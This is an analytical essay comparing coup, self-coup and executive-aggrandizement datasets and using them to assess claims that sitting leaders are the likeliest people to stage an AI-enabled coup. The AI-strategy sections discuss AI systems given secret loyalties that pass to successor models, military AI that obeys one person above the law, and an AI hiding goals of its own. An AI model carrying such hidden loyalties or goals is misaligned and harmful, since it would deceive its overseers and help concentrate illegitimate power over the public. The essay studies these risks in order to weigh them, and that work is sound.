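# Self-coups and executive aggrandizement as paths to an AI-enabled power grab

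## Coup, self-coup, promissory coup and executive aggrandizement

A self-coup, in Spanish *autogolpe*, is a sudden and illegal move by a sitting leader to shut down or override the bodies that limit the leader's power. The standard example is Peru in April 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader achieves a similar result more slowly by weakening the courts, the legislature and the press one after another, mostly by passing laws. Both differ from the classic coup d'état, in which soldiers or other insiders remove the leader.

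Writers on advanced AI have recently taken an interest in these distinctions because they worry about an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes state power by relying on AI systems in place of human supporters. Some of them think the incumbent, the person who already holds the top executive office, is a likely person to attempt one, partly because elected leaders have weakened democracies from inside more often than soldiers have overthrown them since the Cold War. How far this history supports their view depends on what counts as a coup, which scholars define differently.

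### Who acts, and against whom

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier coup datasets and defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to "unseat the sitting executive". Later researchers have used this definition widely. The attempt must be illegal, which excludes the case of a Thai general who advised his prime minister to resign in 2008. The perpetrators must come from within the state, so popular uprisings, rebel armies and invasions don't count, including the Tanzanian invasion that ended Idi Amin's rule in Uganda in 1979. The word "overt" excludes plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. Because the target must be the chief executive, the definition also excludes the events of December 1964 in South Vietnam, when military leaders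 dissolved the High National Council and arrested politicians but left President Phan Khac Suu in his post.

By the same logic, a leader cannot carry out a coup against himself. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 by a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Powell and Thyne left him out because the leader himself sought the extra power, and they removed 52 such events from their list of candidates. Their dataset therefore has no incumbents among its perpetrators, which matters for anyone using it to compare incumbents with soldiers.

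The main forms sort out as follows.

| Form | Who acts | Against whom | How fast | How legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites | The sitting executive | Hours or days | Illegal, with no promise to hand power back |
| Promissory coup | Soldiers or other state elites | An elected sitting executive | Hours or days | Illegal, with a public promise of elections |
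| Self-coup | The incumbent, usually with military backing | The legislature, the courts, the constitution | Hours or days | Illegal |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected incumbent | Courts, legislature, press and opposition, one by one | Years | Mostly legal, by vote or decree |
| Term-limit evasion | The incumbent | The constitutional limit on time in office | Varies | Often legal in form, sometimes openly illegal |

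### What Bermeo found

Much of this vocabulary comes from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) divides the loose term "democratic backsliding", which covers any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy, into six forms. Open-ended coups, self-coups (which she calls executive coups) and blatant election-day fraud were in decline. Promissory coups, executive aggrandizement and what she calls strategic election manipulation were holding steady or growing. Strategic election manipulation covers anything that tilts a contest before polling day without making it look stolen, such as keeping opponents off the ballot, packing the electoral commission or spending state money on the incumbent's campaign.

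She attributes the shift to politicians responding to incentives. Foreign donors began to cut aid to governments that had taken power illegally, so plotters who still went ahead promised elections to escape the sanctions. Election monitors made it harder to stuff ballot boxes, so politicians moved their cheating to the months before the vote. She reads the newer forms as a sign that democracy promotion has had some effect, since leaders now work through elections, legislative majorities and courts.

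A promissory coup ousts an elected government while its makers describe the ouster as a defence of democracy and promise a vote. By Bermeo's (2016) count, such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards, but the underlying numbers are small. The coding list in the article's *Supplemental Material* contains 22 coups in democracies from 1958 to 1989, of which eight were promissory (her own summary beneath the list gives seven of 21), and 13 after 1989, of which 11 were promissory. The number of promissory coups therefore rose from eight in 32 years to 11 in 25, while the number of open-ended coups fell from 14 to two. Most of the increase in the promissory share came from the decline in open-ended coups. Bermeo describes promissory coups as "increasing" in the abstract and "persistent" in the article itself, and "persistent" fits the list better.

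The coding also depends on what the coup-makers announced when they took over, regardless of what they did later. The 1991 coup in Haiti counts as promissory, although the general who led it never held the elections he promised and President Jean-Bertrand Aristide returned only after a foreign intervention. The perpetrators or their favoured candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable. Lesotho was the only case in which Bermeo found that political and civil rights improved substantially afterwards.

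Soldiers or other insiders carry out promissory coups against the person in office. Of the three forms that Bermeo found persisting or growing, only the other two, executive aggrandizement and strategic manipulation, can therefore be evidence that sitting leaders are the main danger.

Self-coups pose a different difficulty. Incumbents carry them out, so they would support the claim, but Bermeo finds them in decline. She lists five in the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti, but only one in a democracy, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. *Unwelcome Change*, a review of research on backsliding by Waldner and Lust (2018), reports the same decline, but it relies on Bermeo and earlier work by Milan Svolik rather than its own count. Bermeo's series stops in 2013, and one event in fourteen years is a thin basis for a trend. Still, the slow legal dismantling of checks was the main replacement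 for military coups. By her account, sudden seizures of power by presidents, which the term "AI-enabled coup" most readily suggests, were becoming rarer along with those by generals. Some of the confusion is over terms, since Tom Davidson, a prominent writer on AI-enabled coups, uses "executive coup" more loosely than Bermeo does.

### When does a legal change count as aggrandizement?

Bermeo says that aggrandizement differs from all coups in that it happens "without executive replacement and at a slower pace". A self-coup also leaves the executive in place, so pace and legality separate it from aggrandizement. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election, and over the next twelve years his governments changed the law a piece at a time, with a vote or a statute behind each step. A 2004 revision of the penal code exposed journalists to prosecution, a 2010 referendum let the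 president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court, and a 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges. Within six months of that law, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

Ecuador shows how close executive aggrandizement can come to a self-coup. In 2007 Rafael Correa asked voters to approve elections for a constitutional assembly, and 82 percent did. He then persuaded the new assembly to force the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its legislative work. Fujimori had also removed a hostile Congress, but by decree and all at once. Bermeo classifies Correa's case as aggrandizement because he worked through elections, and she adds that many of his changes, like some of Erdoğan's, had a real democratizing side. Correa's three elected predecessors had all lost office early, and the institutions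 he attacked were already in poor condition.

Cases of executive aggrandizement are hard to identify because governments often change electoral rules and reorganize courts, and most of them are not dismantling democracy. *Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (Laebens 2023) offers a stricter test. An elected leader is aggrandizing when he or she tries to weaken both horizontal accountability (to courts, legislatures and oversight bodies) and vertical accountability (to voters and the opposition) at roughly the same time, without suspending democratic institutions altogether. The test requires both because a leader who attacks only one may be experimenting within democratic limits, while one who attacks both probably wants to rule unchecked.

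Laebens then applies the definition to data from Varieties of Democracy, a project that asks thousands of country experts to rate institutions year by year. Five indicators measure the horizontal side (such as judicial purges and whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice), and seven measure the vertical side (such as harassment of journalists and the autonomy of the election authority). A country becomes a candidate if at least one indicator on each side has fallen significantly within five years, and Laebens keeps it only if it was a democracy when the leader first won office. Waldner and Lust similarly guard against false alarms by requiring damage on at least two of three dimensions (competition, participation and accountability) before they classify a case as backsliding.

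Laebens's definition is also more useful for studying who stops incumbents because it treats aggrandizement as an *attempt*. Researchers who select only democracies that declined will find Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela but miss the leaders who tried and failed.

### Two rival schemes

*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which covers coups since the Second World War and records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they stood in relation to the ruling regime. Their relation to the regime helps distinguish coups that bring down a whole regime from those in which members of the ruling group replace one leader with another. Bermeo's scheme does not make this distinction. It classifies coups by what the coup-makers promised, so a promissory coup can be of either kind. Neither distinction covers incumbents as perpetrators.

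Zhu Qi's doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), instead builds a category for incumbents alone. It defines an "autocoup" as the extension of a leader's tenure beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means, so gaining power without gaining time does not count. Bermeo dates Fujimori's executive coup to 1992, when he closed Congress, but Qi codes it only from 1993, when a new constitution let him run again, although the thesis's introduction refers to "the 1992 autocoup".

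Qi gives three reasons for the choice. A coup cuts a leader's tenure short, so its mirror image should prolong it. Tenure is also easier to measure than power. It is hard to say whether suspending the constitution without dissolving congress counts as a self-coup, but much easier to say whether a leader stayed past the end of their term. These first two reasons are good. I doubt the third, that it would be "illogical" for leaders to amass power unless they meant to stay, since they would only be strengthening their successors.

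A president may want unchecked power for a single term, to escape prosecution or push through a programme, and may expect a loyal ally to inherit that power. The gap is serious for AI-enabled power grabs, because a leader who gained complete control within a month would have done the damage long before any term limit applied.

Qi's category is also wider than a self-coup in that it includes moves that are legal on their face but defeat the purpose of the term limit. Examples include Carlos Menem's constitutional amendment in Argentina, which allowed him to stand again, and Vladimir Putin's swap of offices with Dmitry Medvedev in 2008. Qi's "autocoup" is therefore closer to term-limit evasion than to what Fujimori did in 1992. Under this definition, Qi dropped 229 of the 279 "incumbent takeovers" in the starting dataset because the leader had gained power but not more time in office.

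### Honduras, 2009

On 28 June 2009 Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Zelaya had been pressing for a vote on whether to call a constituent assembly. The Supreme Court had ruled against the plan, and his opponents accused him of preparing to lift the constitutional ban on re-election. Congress then installed its own speaker as president.

Soldiers removed the chief executive, so under Powell and Thyne's criteria only the legality of Zelaya's removal is open to argument. Its defenders pointed to a court order for his arrest, but an arrest order does not authorize flying a president out of the country. Bermeo codes the removal as a promissory coup. The election came five months later. The candidate allied with Zelaya withdrew, and Porfirio Lobo won with nearly 57 percent of the vote. Lobo's National Party had been a key member of the coalition behind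 the coup.

Whether a self-coup came first depends, under Qi's definition, on whether Zelaya was trying to extend his tenure. The evidence for that was a suspicion about what a future assembly might do. Powell and Thyne refuse to code alleged plots because governments have reason to make them up. Coup-makers have the same reason to allege that the president was about to seize power, and coding their claims as fact would record many victims as perpetrators. Even if the suspicion was right, the soldiers' act was still a coup against an incumbent and should be counted as one. Qi's examples of leaders who secured a second term by changing the rules include a later Honduran president, Juan Orlando Hernández of the National Party, who governed from 2014 to 2022.

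### The United States, 6 January 2021

The storming of the US Capitol is harder to classify, because even the identity of the main actor is disputed. A crowd broke into the building while Congress was certifying the presidential election that Donald Trump had lost. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which maintains a large register of coups, first classed the event as an attempted dissident coup, its term for a coup initiated by a small group of discontents outside the leadership (Cline Center, 2021). According to PolitiFact, the center wrote that clear evidence of executive-branch involvement would also make the event an attempted auto-coup.

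In December 2022 the Cline Center decided that it had evidence to call the January 6 attack on the US Capitol an attempted auto-coup, based partly on sworn testimony to the House committee that investigated the attack. *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) applies both the auto-coup and dissident coup labels, because different people took part for different purposes. It concludes that organized groups inside the crowd meant to usurp the authority of Congress and that Trump was actively involved in trying to displace it. Trump denies wrongdoing. The change log of the Cline Center (2020) dataset shows that the dissident label was then removed by mistake and restored a week later, with no further change to the case up to January 2025.

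The center can call this a coup because its definition covers more targets than Powell and Thyne's. It includes any organized effort that poses a credible threat to displace the authority of the highest level of any branch of government by illegal or irregular means. Powell and Thyne would have to exclude the event because nobody tried to remove the president, which is also why they exclude South Vietnam in 1964. To the extent that the president himself was behind it, it would belong with the 52 self-coups they discarded.

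Qi also counts it, as a failed autocoup, and names Trump as a prominent example. Qi bases this on the refusal to accept the election result and leave office on time, which would qualify even if nobody had entered the Capitol, whereas the Cline Center bases its classification on the attempt to take a decision out of the hands of Congress. Bermeo's categories fit least well. Her executive coup involves a leader "suspending the constitution outright", which did not happen, and about two months of efforts after an election hardly amount to a gradual weakening of checks.

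The January 6 attack on the US Capitol was an attempted self-coup if the term covers any sudden, illegal move by an incumbent to override the bodies that limit him, and if the Cline Center is right about Trump's part. If the Cline Center is wrong about Trump's part, the attack was an attempted dissident coup, which would be evidence against the idea that incumbents are the people to watch.

### Veto players

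In all of these forms except the open-ended and promissory coup, an incumbent pushes against people who can say no. Political scientists call such people veto players. George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defines one as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change in the status quo. Institutional veto players get their position from the constitution; in the United States they are the president, the House and the Senate. Partisan veto players emerge from party politics inside such institutions, like the parties in a governing coalition, any of which can block a bill by threatening to walk out. Tsebelis wanted to explain why some countries change their policies easily and others hardly at all. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept.

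He adds that a veto player whose preferences fall within the range of the others makes no difference and should not be counted. This rule describes aggrandizement rather well, since a legislature that always agrees with the president still exists on paper but no longer acts as a check. Correa's party won 73 percent of the seats in Ecuador's 2013 legislative election, more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so he did not have to close the legislature.

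Tsebelis's scheme deals with decisions made by the rules, so it leaves out military officers. A leader who breaks the rules does not need anyone's formal consent but does need many people to obey, including soldiers to surround the parliament, police to make arrests and officials to treat the decrees as law. It therefore makes sense to define a veto player as anyone whose agreement *or compliance* a leader needs and whose refusal can stop the move. In 1962, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, made a bid for power that Powell and Thyne code as a coup attempt. They attribute its failure to his inability to win support throughout the military. They also observe that civilians often start such attempts alone and that the army decides afterwards whether they succeed.

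A veto player such as a court or legislature decides as a body, in public, and its decision has legal force. A soldier can also be a veto player, but a soldier's refusal has no legal force, and a commander can usually replace one soldier. Stopping an order therefore takes many refusals together, or one by somebody who is hard to replace.

Laebens distinguishes self-coups from executive aggrandizement by their reliance on coercion. In a self-coup, the incumbent suddenly suspends democratic institutions with the military's backing. Aggrandizement relies mainly on votes in parliament, rulings from friendly judges and majorities at the polls. AI systems that replaced the soldiers and officials whose obedience a self-coup requires would remove the obstacle to self-coups, which Bermeo found in decline. They would do much less, at least directly, to remove the obstacles to aggrandizement, which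 she found spreading, because the leader still has to win elections.

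## What writers on AI-enabled coups say about sitting leaders

In April 2025 Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe what could happen if AI did the work of the soldiers and officials a leader now depends on. They name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They don't rank the three groups, and in a footnote they decline to estimate how many people in such positions would try.

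Writers on AI-enabled coups have in mind AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025. It would surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and it could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Nearly all of their argument depends on such systems being developed.

### Three risk factors, and who could use them

Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one person or office above the law and other authorities. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who orders the use of AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign, the courts let the plan go ahead, and AI replaces the staff who might have refused an order. Heads of state have a ready excuse for demanding this loyalty because they are often the formal commanders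 of the armed forces. A company's chief executive can demand the same obedience from the AI systems that replace its engineers, but has no such claim on an army.

Secret loyalty is an AI's disposition to serve one person or group while appearing neutral. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger here. A chief executive who had replaced the human engineers with AI could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until a military deployed systems that carried it. Government officials or foreign adversaries might attempt the same, but would first need access to the development process.

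Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise, as the first project to automate its own research pulls ahead, or as a government merges its country's projects into one. They also expect AI to replace staff within each project, and security rules to limit the strongest models to a few people. The projects' executives have this access from the start. A head of state would have to demand it, probably on grounds of national security, or take over the project.

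Sitting leaders are therefore well placed to get AI systems that are openly loyal to them, while company leaders are better placed to get hidden loyalty and exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues also stress that these three advantages reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to AI advisers could ask them how to get personally loyal systems into the army, and whether those systems would really go along with a coup.

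### Who would carry out a coup with military AI

Davidson and colleagues devote about seven pages of their report to four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and fewer than three to conventional coups and democratic backsliding combined.

| Path | How it works | Who could take it, according to Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI obeys one person even when the order is illegal | A head of state or military official |
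| Secret loyalties | Military AI covertly serves someone outside the chain of command | Most likely the leader of an AI project |
| Hacking | Someone with far better cyber capabilities disables some military systems and takes over others | Anyone with exclusive access; their example is a president |
| Secret build-out of forces | AI designs and makes weapons without human workers who might talk | A head of state, military official or leader of an AI project |
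| Conventional coups and backsliding | AI supplies strategy, propaganda, surveillance and obedient staff | A head of state or military officials, and possibly the leader of an AI project |

In this scheme, "military" describes the weapons, whoever gives the orders, so the category includes self-coups by presidents as well as coups by generals. Incumbents could use at least three of the four military paths, so counting pages understates how much of the report concerns them.

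The invented scenarios in the chapters on risk factors and paths give a fairer measure. Five of the eight end with someone taking over a country, and those who do are two sitting leaders, two heads of AI projects and one group of officers. In one of the five, the sitting leader is the victim. A scientist whom the US government appointed to run its national AI project has built secret loyalties into the army's robots, and he orders them to surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Two of the three scenarios that stop short of a coup involve a head of state who gets AI systems to follow his orders too readily. On this count, Davidson and colleagues treat presidents and company heads as roughly equal dangers.

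One scenario in the literature on AI-enabled coups, called an executive coup, involves no military AI. A head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new government agency, and gains sole access to a huge AI workforce skilled in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides with targeted messages, and he uses the AI to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. He then launches a cyber attack on his own country's critical infrastructure, which investigators attribute to a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. Finally, he replaces the legislature with a body of his own and meets no meaningful opposition.

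Most of this scenario is executive aggrandizement, and only the last step resembles Fujimori's self-coup in Peru. It also requires AI persuasive enough to deliver landslides and an opposition with nothing comparable. Davidson and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration and don't estimate how likely any step is.

They do connect this slow route to military AI, arguing that a leader who has already removed checks and balances would find it easier to have such systems built to obey him. Backsliding could then prepare the way for a coup with military AI, so the two parts of their account are more closely connected than the number of pages given to each suggests.

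### Presidents compared with company heads

Davidson compared the actors more directly in August 2025, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said that mature democracies have proved robust against military coups but recently look much less robust against executive coups. He cited Hungary and Venezuela, and added that many commentators see the same process under way in the United States. He gave no counts, and his claim is that executive coups, though also rare, are less rare than military coups in these democracies.

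When Filan asked whether an executive coup is the same as a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, Davidson said it was exactly that. But he had just described a head of state filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law a little at a time, which is executive aggrandizement. He acknowledged that the concept is fuzzy, since observers tend to declare a coup only near the end of such a process. He could say that Venezuela was a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and authoritarian by 2020, but he could not name the day of the coup.

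The loose usage matters because Davidson's evidence, from Hungary and Venezuela, concerns aggrandizement, while his main worry concerns self-coups. The most extreme danger he sees from AI is an army of robots that obeys the president and could be used in a self-coup. Frequent aggrandizement is not by itself evidence that sudden self-coups are likely.

His account of how a president would use such an army partly closes the gap. He expects a gradual takeover rather than a single day of tanks and decrees. The president would probably show no more force than necessary, because he would still want people to see his rule as legitimate. He would ignore one limit on his power and then another, replace uncooperative staff with AI, and order drones to clear a protest that human soldiers would have left alone. People would slowly realize that nobody could stop him. Such a takeover would be as gradual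 as aggrandizement but as coercive as a self-coup, and counting self-coups or aggrandizing leaders would not measure how often it happens.

Davidson compared this danger with a coup by an AI company and saw arguments on both sides. A company has exclusive access to its own models by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it. But a company must keep its systems' loyalty secret, whereas a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason at each step. Someone might discover the company's secret years later by running a new test on stored copies of the model, or an employee might find traces of it in the training data. The company's AI would also have to get the loyalty into hundreds of different weapons and control systems, past reviews by contractors and a military that already worries about foreign sabotage.

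Precedent also suggests that a president is likelier than a company to stage a coup, though perhaps only because company coups need technology that didn't exist before. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a country. He attributed this to the firm's need for soldiers to operate the weapons and the need for several competing suppliers to collude. Autonomous weapons could remove the first obstacle, and a market with only one leading AI developer could remove the second. He called a company coup more speculative because it has no precedent, but plausible enough to take very seriously.

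Filan suggested another obstacle. A company that managed to hide a loyalty inside its AI ought to worry that the AI was hiding goals of its own, and that a coup would put the AI in charge. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than anyone outside it. He conceded, though, that executives who feared hidden goals would hesitate to push their systems into the military. He thought a president would hesitate for the same reason, but only if the president knew the AI was unreliable.

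He also said that singular loyalty in widely deployed military systems could be enough for an executive coup on its own, because the strategy is obvious and a president wouldn't need brilliant AI advice to find it. He thought it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without such deployment. This comparison supports the focus on sitting leaders more than his other judgments do, because the route that depends least on brilliant AI is the one most open to someone who already commands an army.

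### The 10 percent estimate

Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He gave roughly the same probability that AI systems themselves would take over. He thought several conditions were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies controlling the best systems, while perhaps two further steps each had about a 40 percent chance. If those two steps are independent, the chance of both is 16 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent.

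The two uncertain steps he described both concern companies. One was whether an executive would do something as drastic as building a secret loyalty into the company's AI, and the other was whether the plan would work technically. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a coup could come from a company or from the executive branch and the two probabilities might need to be added. The 10 percent is therefore not an estimate of the danger from a sitting president.

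He was more worried about countries that are already fairly autocratic. He said China and Russia run a very large risk of an executive coup, because their leaders have already taken half or more of the necessary steps. He granted that people would be less likely to call it a coup in China, since it might only cement the existing system. Evidence about elected leaders who dismantle democracies has little bearing on these countries, where few independent institutions remain. The worry about them is based on how much power the leader already has and how much AI could add to it.

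### Hadshar's oligarchs

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile Rose Hadshar wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives sitting leaders a smaller role than the Forethought report she co-wrote. She published the profile in April 2025 and updated it in December. In it she says that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship and that mature democracies almost never have coups.

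She begins her explanation of how AI might let a small group seize a government with an automated military coup, which could happen through a flawed command structure, secret loyalties or hacking. She addresses self-coups in a note, where she says she means to include any case in which a small group ends up with ultimate control, and that the line between backsliding and an executive coup is "blurry and political".

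Her opening scenario begins with the same move as the executive coup in the Forethought report, but the plot is otherwise almost the reverse. The US government puts all American AI development under one council of officials and company executives because it fears China. A company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives of the two companies steer every major decision. Centralizing AI development makes the head of state all-powerful in the Forethought scenario but irrelevant in hers, because different people control the systems that the central project runs on.

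Hadshar went further in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. She described a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups in the parties choose the candidates with help from big technology companies' AI systems. The candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. She was not mainly imagining robot armies. A sitting president in this future might keep the office but lose most of its power.

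She also pointed out that government oversight of AI companies might make a company coup less likely but abuse by officials more likely, so a safeguard aimed at the less dangerous actor could do harm.

Other writers on the subject don't specify who would seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring, lists human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence". The literature that does compare actors is small. Announcing her profile in *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar called it one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. The main writers in this literature, Davidson and Hadshar, both work at Forethought and co-wrote the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, so their agreement adds little evidence. Their difference in emphasis may be more informative, because it arose despite their shared starting point.

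### The argument in three premises

No single author makes the full case that sitting leaders are the people to watch. The following version combines claims that Davidson and his co-authors make in different places.

1. Incumbents extend their power more often than outsiders seize it.
2. AI helps incumbents more than it helps their rivals.
3. The checks that stopped incumbents in the past would weaken.

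If all three hold, a sitting head of state is a likely candidate, and perhaps the most likely one, to take unchecked power with the help of AI.

The first premise comes closest to Davidson's remarks about mature democracies, and it is the only one that historical data can test directly. Hadshar does not contradict it. She calls full backsliding "rare" and says coups "almost never" happen in mature democracies, which is the same order Davidson gives, but she gives that order less weight when she turns to AI. The premise also needs a fair unit of comparison. An attempted coup is over in days, while a leader may weaken the courts for ten years without ending democracy, so the result depends on whether one counts attempts, successes or democracies that ended.

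Davidson's claim that a president can openly demand loyal AI supports the second premise. But he also observes that companies have the best systems by default, which counts against it, as does Hadshar's scenario. Much depends on who counts as a "rival", because a president could gain a great deal over the opposition party and the generals and still lose to the companies that build the AI.

To support the third premise, Davidson and colleagues point to human refusal. Soldiers often decline to join coups, and officials resist or leak orders they think improper. If AI did their work, they would have no chance to refuse. This helps show how dangerous incumbents would be, but not that they would be more dangerous than anyone else, because human refusal also restrains generals and company executives.

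The third premise is in some tension with the first, because past frequencies are a good guide to the future only if the conditions that produced them persist. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If robots replaced those soldiers, a general or a company that controlled the robots would not face that restraint, and the historical pattern of presidents outdoing generals might no longer hold. The historical record therefore becomes a weaker guide to who would first use AI to seize power as AI replaces more people.

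## How often power is seized from outside and extended from inside

Worldwide, soldiers and other state insiders have attempted about three coups for every sudden self-coup since 1950. Since 2000, however, elected leaders have ended more democracies than soldiers have, mostly by slow means. Incumbents have therefore extended their power more often than outsiders have seized it only in some countries and years, and only if slow takeovers count.

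### Coups since 1950

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and clustered again in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Qi, using a later version of their list, counts 493 since 1950. If nobody revised the earlier entries, 36 attempts took place from 2011 to 2023, or just under three a year, compared with about seven and a half a year from 1950 to 2010.

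Africa accounts for 219 of the 493 and for most of the recent successful coups. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Guinea and Sudan in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, in Niger and Gabon in 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. Few of these coups ended a democracy. The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso removed leaders whom the first had brought in, and one family had ruled Gabon for more than half a century. Some lists also record the Sudanese coup as a self-coup, because General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan already chaired the country's governing council.

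Other datasets broadly agree but have different totals. In the Colpus data, about half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed, and nearly three-quarters took place in dictatorships. The Cline Center's list is much longer, with 1,161 events in its February 2026 version, because it includes conspiracies that never became attempts, as well as coups by rebels, dissidents and sitting leaders. Its last two updates added 161 of those events, and 113 of these came from reviewing other researchers' data, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded. The list grew mainly because the center searched more sources, so its growth doesn't show that coups have become more common.

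### Self-coups and slower takeovers

The most often cited count of self-coups is 148 attempts between 1946 and the start of 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. It goes back to a Washington Post article by David Nakamura from 5 January 2021. People usually cite it without listing the cases, which makes it hard to check.

Goldsmith (2024) gives a firmer figure in *Power Grabs from the Top*. He combined eight existing datasets with his own research and found 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022. He defines a self-coup as a rapid move by a sitting leader to keep or extend power illegitimately. The near match with 148 may be a coincidence. Another 90 candidate events met only some of his criteria, and including them would raise his total to 237. He reports that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

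They also disagree about the trend. Bermeo found that self-coups were declining up to 2013. After President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea briefly declared martial law in December 2024, scholars behind the Colpus dataset wrote in Asia Times that self-coups were becoming more common, citing their count for the past decade. Both could be right, since most of that decade falls after Bermeo's data ends. An increase in self-coups would strengthen the case for watching incumbents, but with about two a year worldwide, the classification of a few borderline cases could create or erase a trend.

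Qi counts 83 attempted "autocoups" between 1945 and 2023, including only attempts by leaders to stay past their term. Of these, 64 (77 percent) succeeded, compared with about 50 percent of coups. The most common method was to legalize re-election, which succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts. All ten leaders who tried to abolish term limits succeeded. Qi's table shows no successes for leaders who refused to accept an election result, but the accompanying text mentions one success in four attempts.

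The two success rates are based on different definitions of success. On Powell's data page, a coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, whereas an autocoup succeeds if the leader secures extra time in office, which can mean years. Leaders also choose when to try, and Qi suggests that the boldest methods worked so often because only leaders who already controlled the courts, the legislature and the security forces dared to use them. The 77 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how a weaker president would fare.

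*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2022) gives the broadest count of incumbents extending their power. It includes any event in which a ruling leader, in a democracy or a dictatorship, significantly reduces the constraints on his or her power, and finds 495 such events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019.

| Dataset | What it counts | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
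| Powell and Thyne, as updated in Qi | Coup attempts against the executive | 1950–2023 | 493 | 6.7 |
| Cline Center | Coups of all kinds, including conspiracies and self-coups | 1945–2025 | 1,161 | 14.3 |
| Goldsmith | Sudden self-coups | 1950–2022 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Qi | Attempts to stay past the end of a term | 1945–2023 | 83 | 1.1 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Incumbent takeovers, fast or slow | 1918–2019 | 495 | 4.9 |

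Coup attempts outnumber every kind of move by incumbents in this table. Including slow takeovers narrows the gap a good deal, but partly because some leaders are counted several times. Counting each leader once gives only 2.7 a year.

Most of these events happened in dictatorships, so they are weak evidence of whether an elected president is dangerous. In democracies, coup attempts still outnumber autocoups in Qi's data, 99 to 30. All but one of those autocoups took place in presidential democracies, partly because of how Qi defines the term. Most prime ministers have no term limit to evade, and weakening every court in the country would not count as an autocoup.

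### Attempts per democracy per year

Totals since 1945 obscure the change that interests writers on AI-enabled coups, because it came late in the period. They also don't account for the growing number of democracies. If the number of democracies doubles and the number of coups stays the same, the average risk to each democracy halves. Researchers therefore divide the number of events by country-years. One democracy observed for one year is one democratic country-year.

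Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, analysed 5,563 democratic country-years between 1920 and 2019. They distinguish executive removals, in which a coup or foreign occupation ends a democracy, from executive takeovers, in which the incumbent ends it through a self-coup or gradually. Using a statistical model, they estimate that since 2000 the yearly chance of a military coup has fallen by 0.9 percentage points and the chance of an executive takeover has risen by 0.6 points. The overall risk is slightly lower than before, but a larger share of it comes from incumbents.

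Their figures allow a rough calculation of the rates themselves.

1. Between 2000 and 2019, 47 democratic countries either broke down or went through serious backsliding, and 75 others did neither. That makes 122 countries, and at most 2,440 country-years over twenty years.
2. Democracy broke down 28 times. Incumbents were responsible for seven of the eight breakdowns that followed measured backsliding, and for more than half of the other 20. They therefore ended at least 18 democracies, while coups and occupations ended at most ten.
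3. Dividing by 2,440 gives about 0.7 takeovers and 0.4 removals for every 100 democratic country-years. The true rates are somewhat higher because not every country was a democracy throughout, but the ratio between them stays the same.
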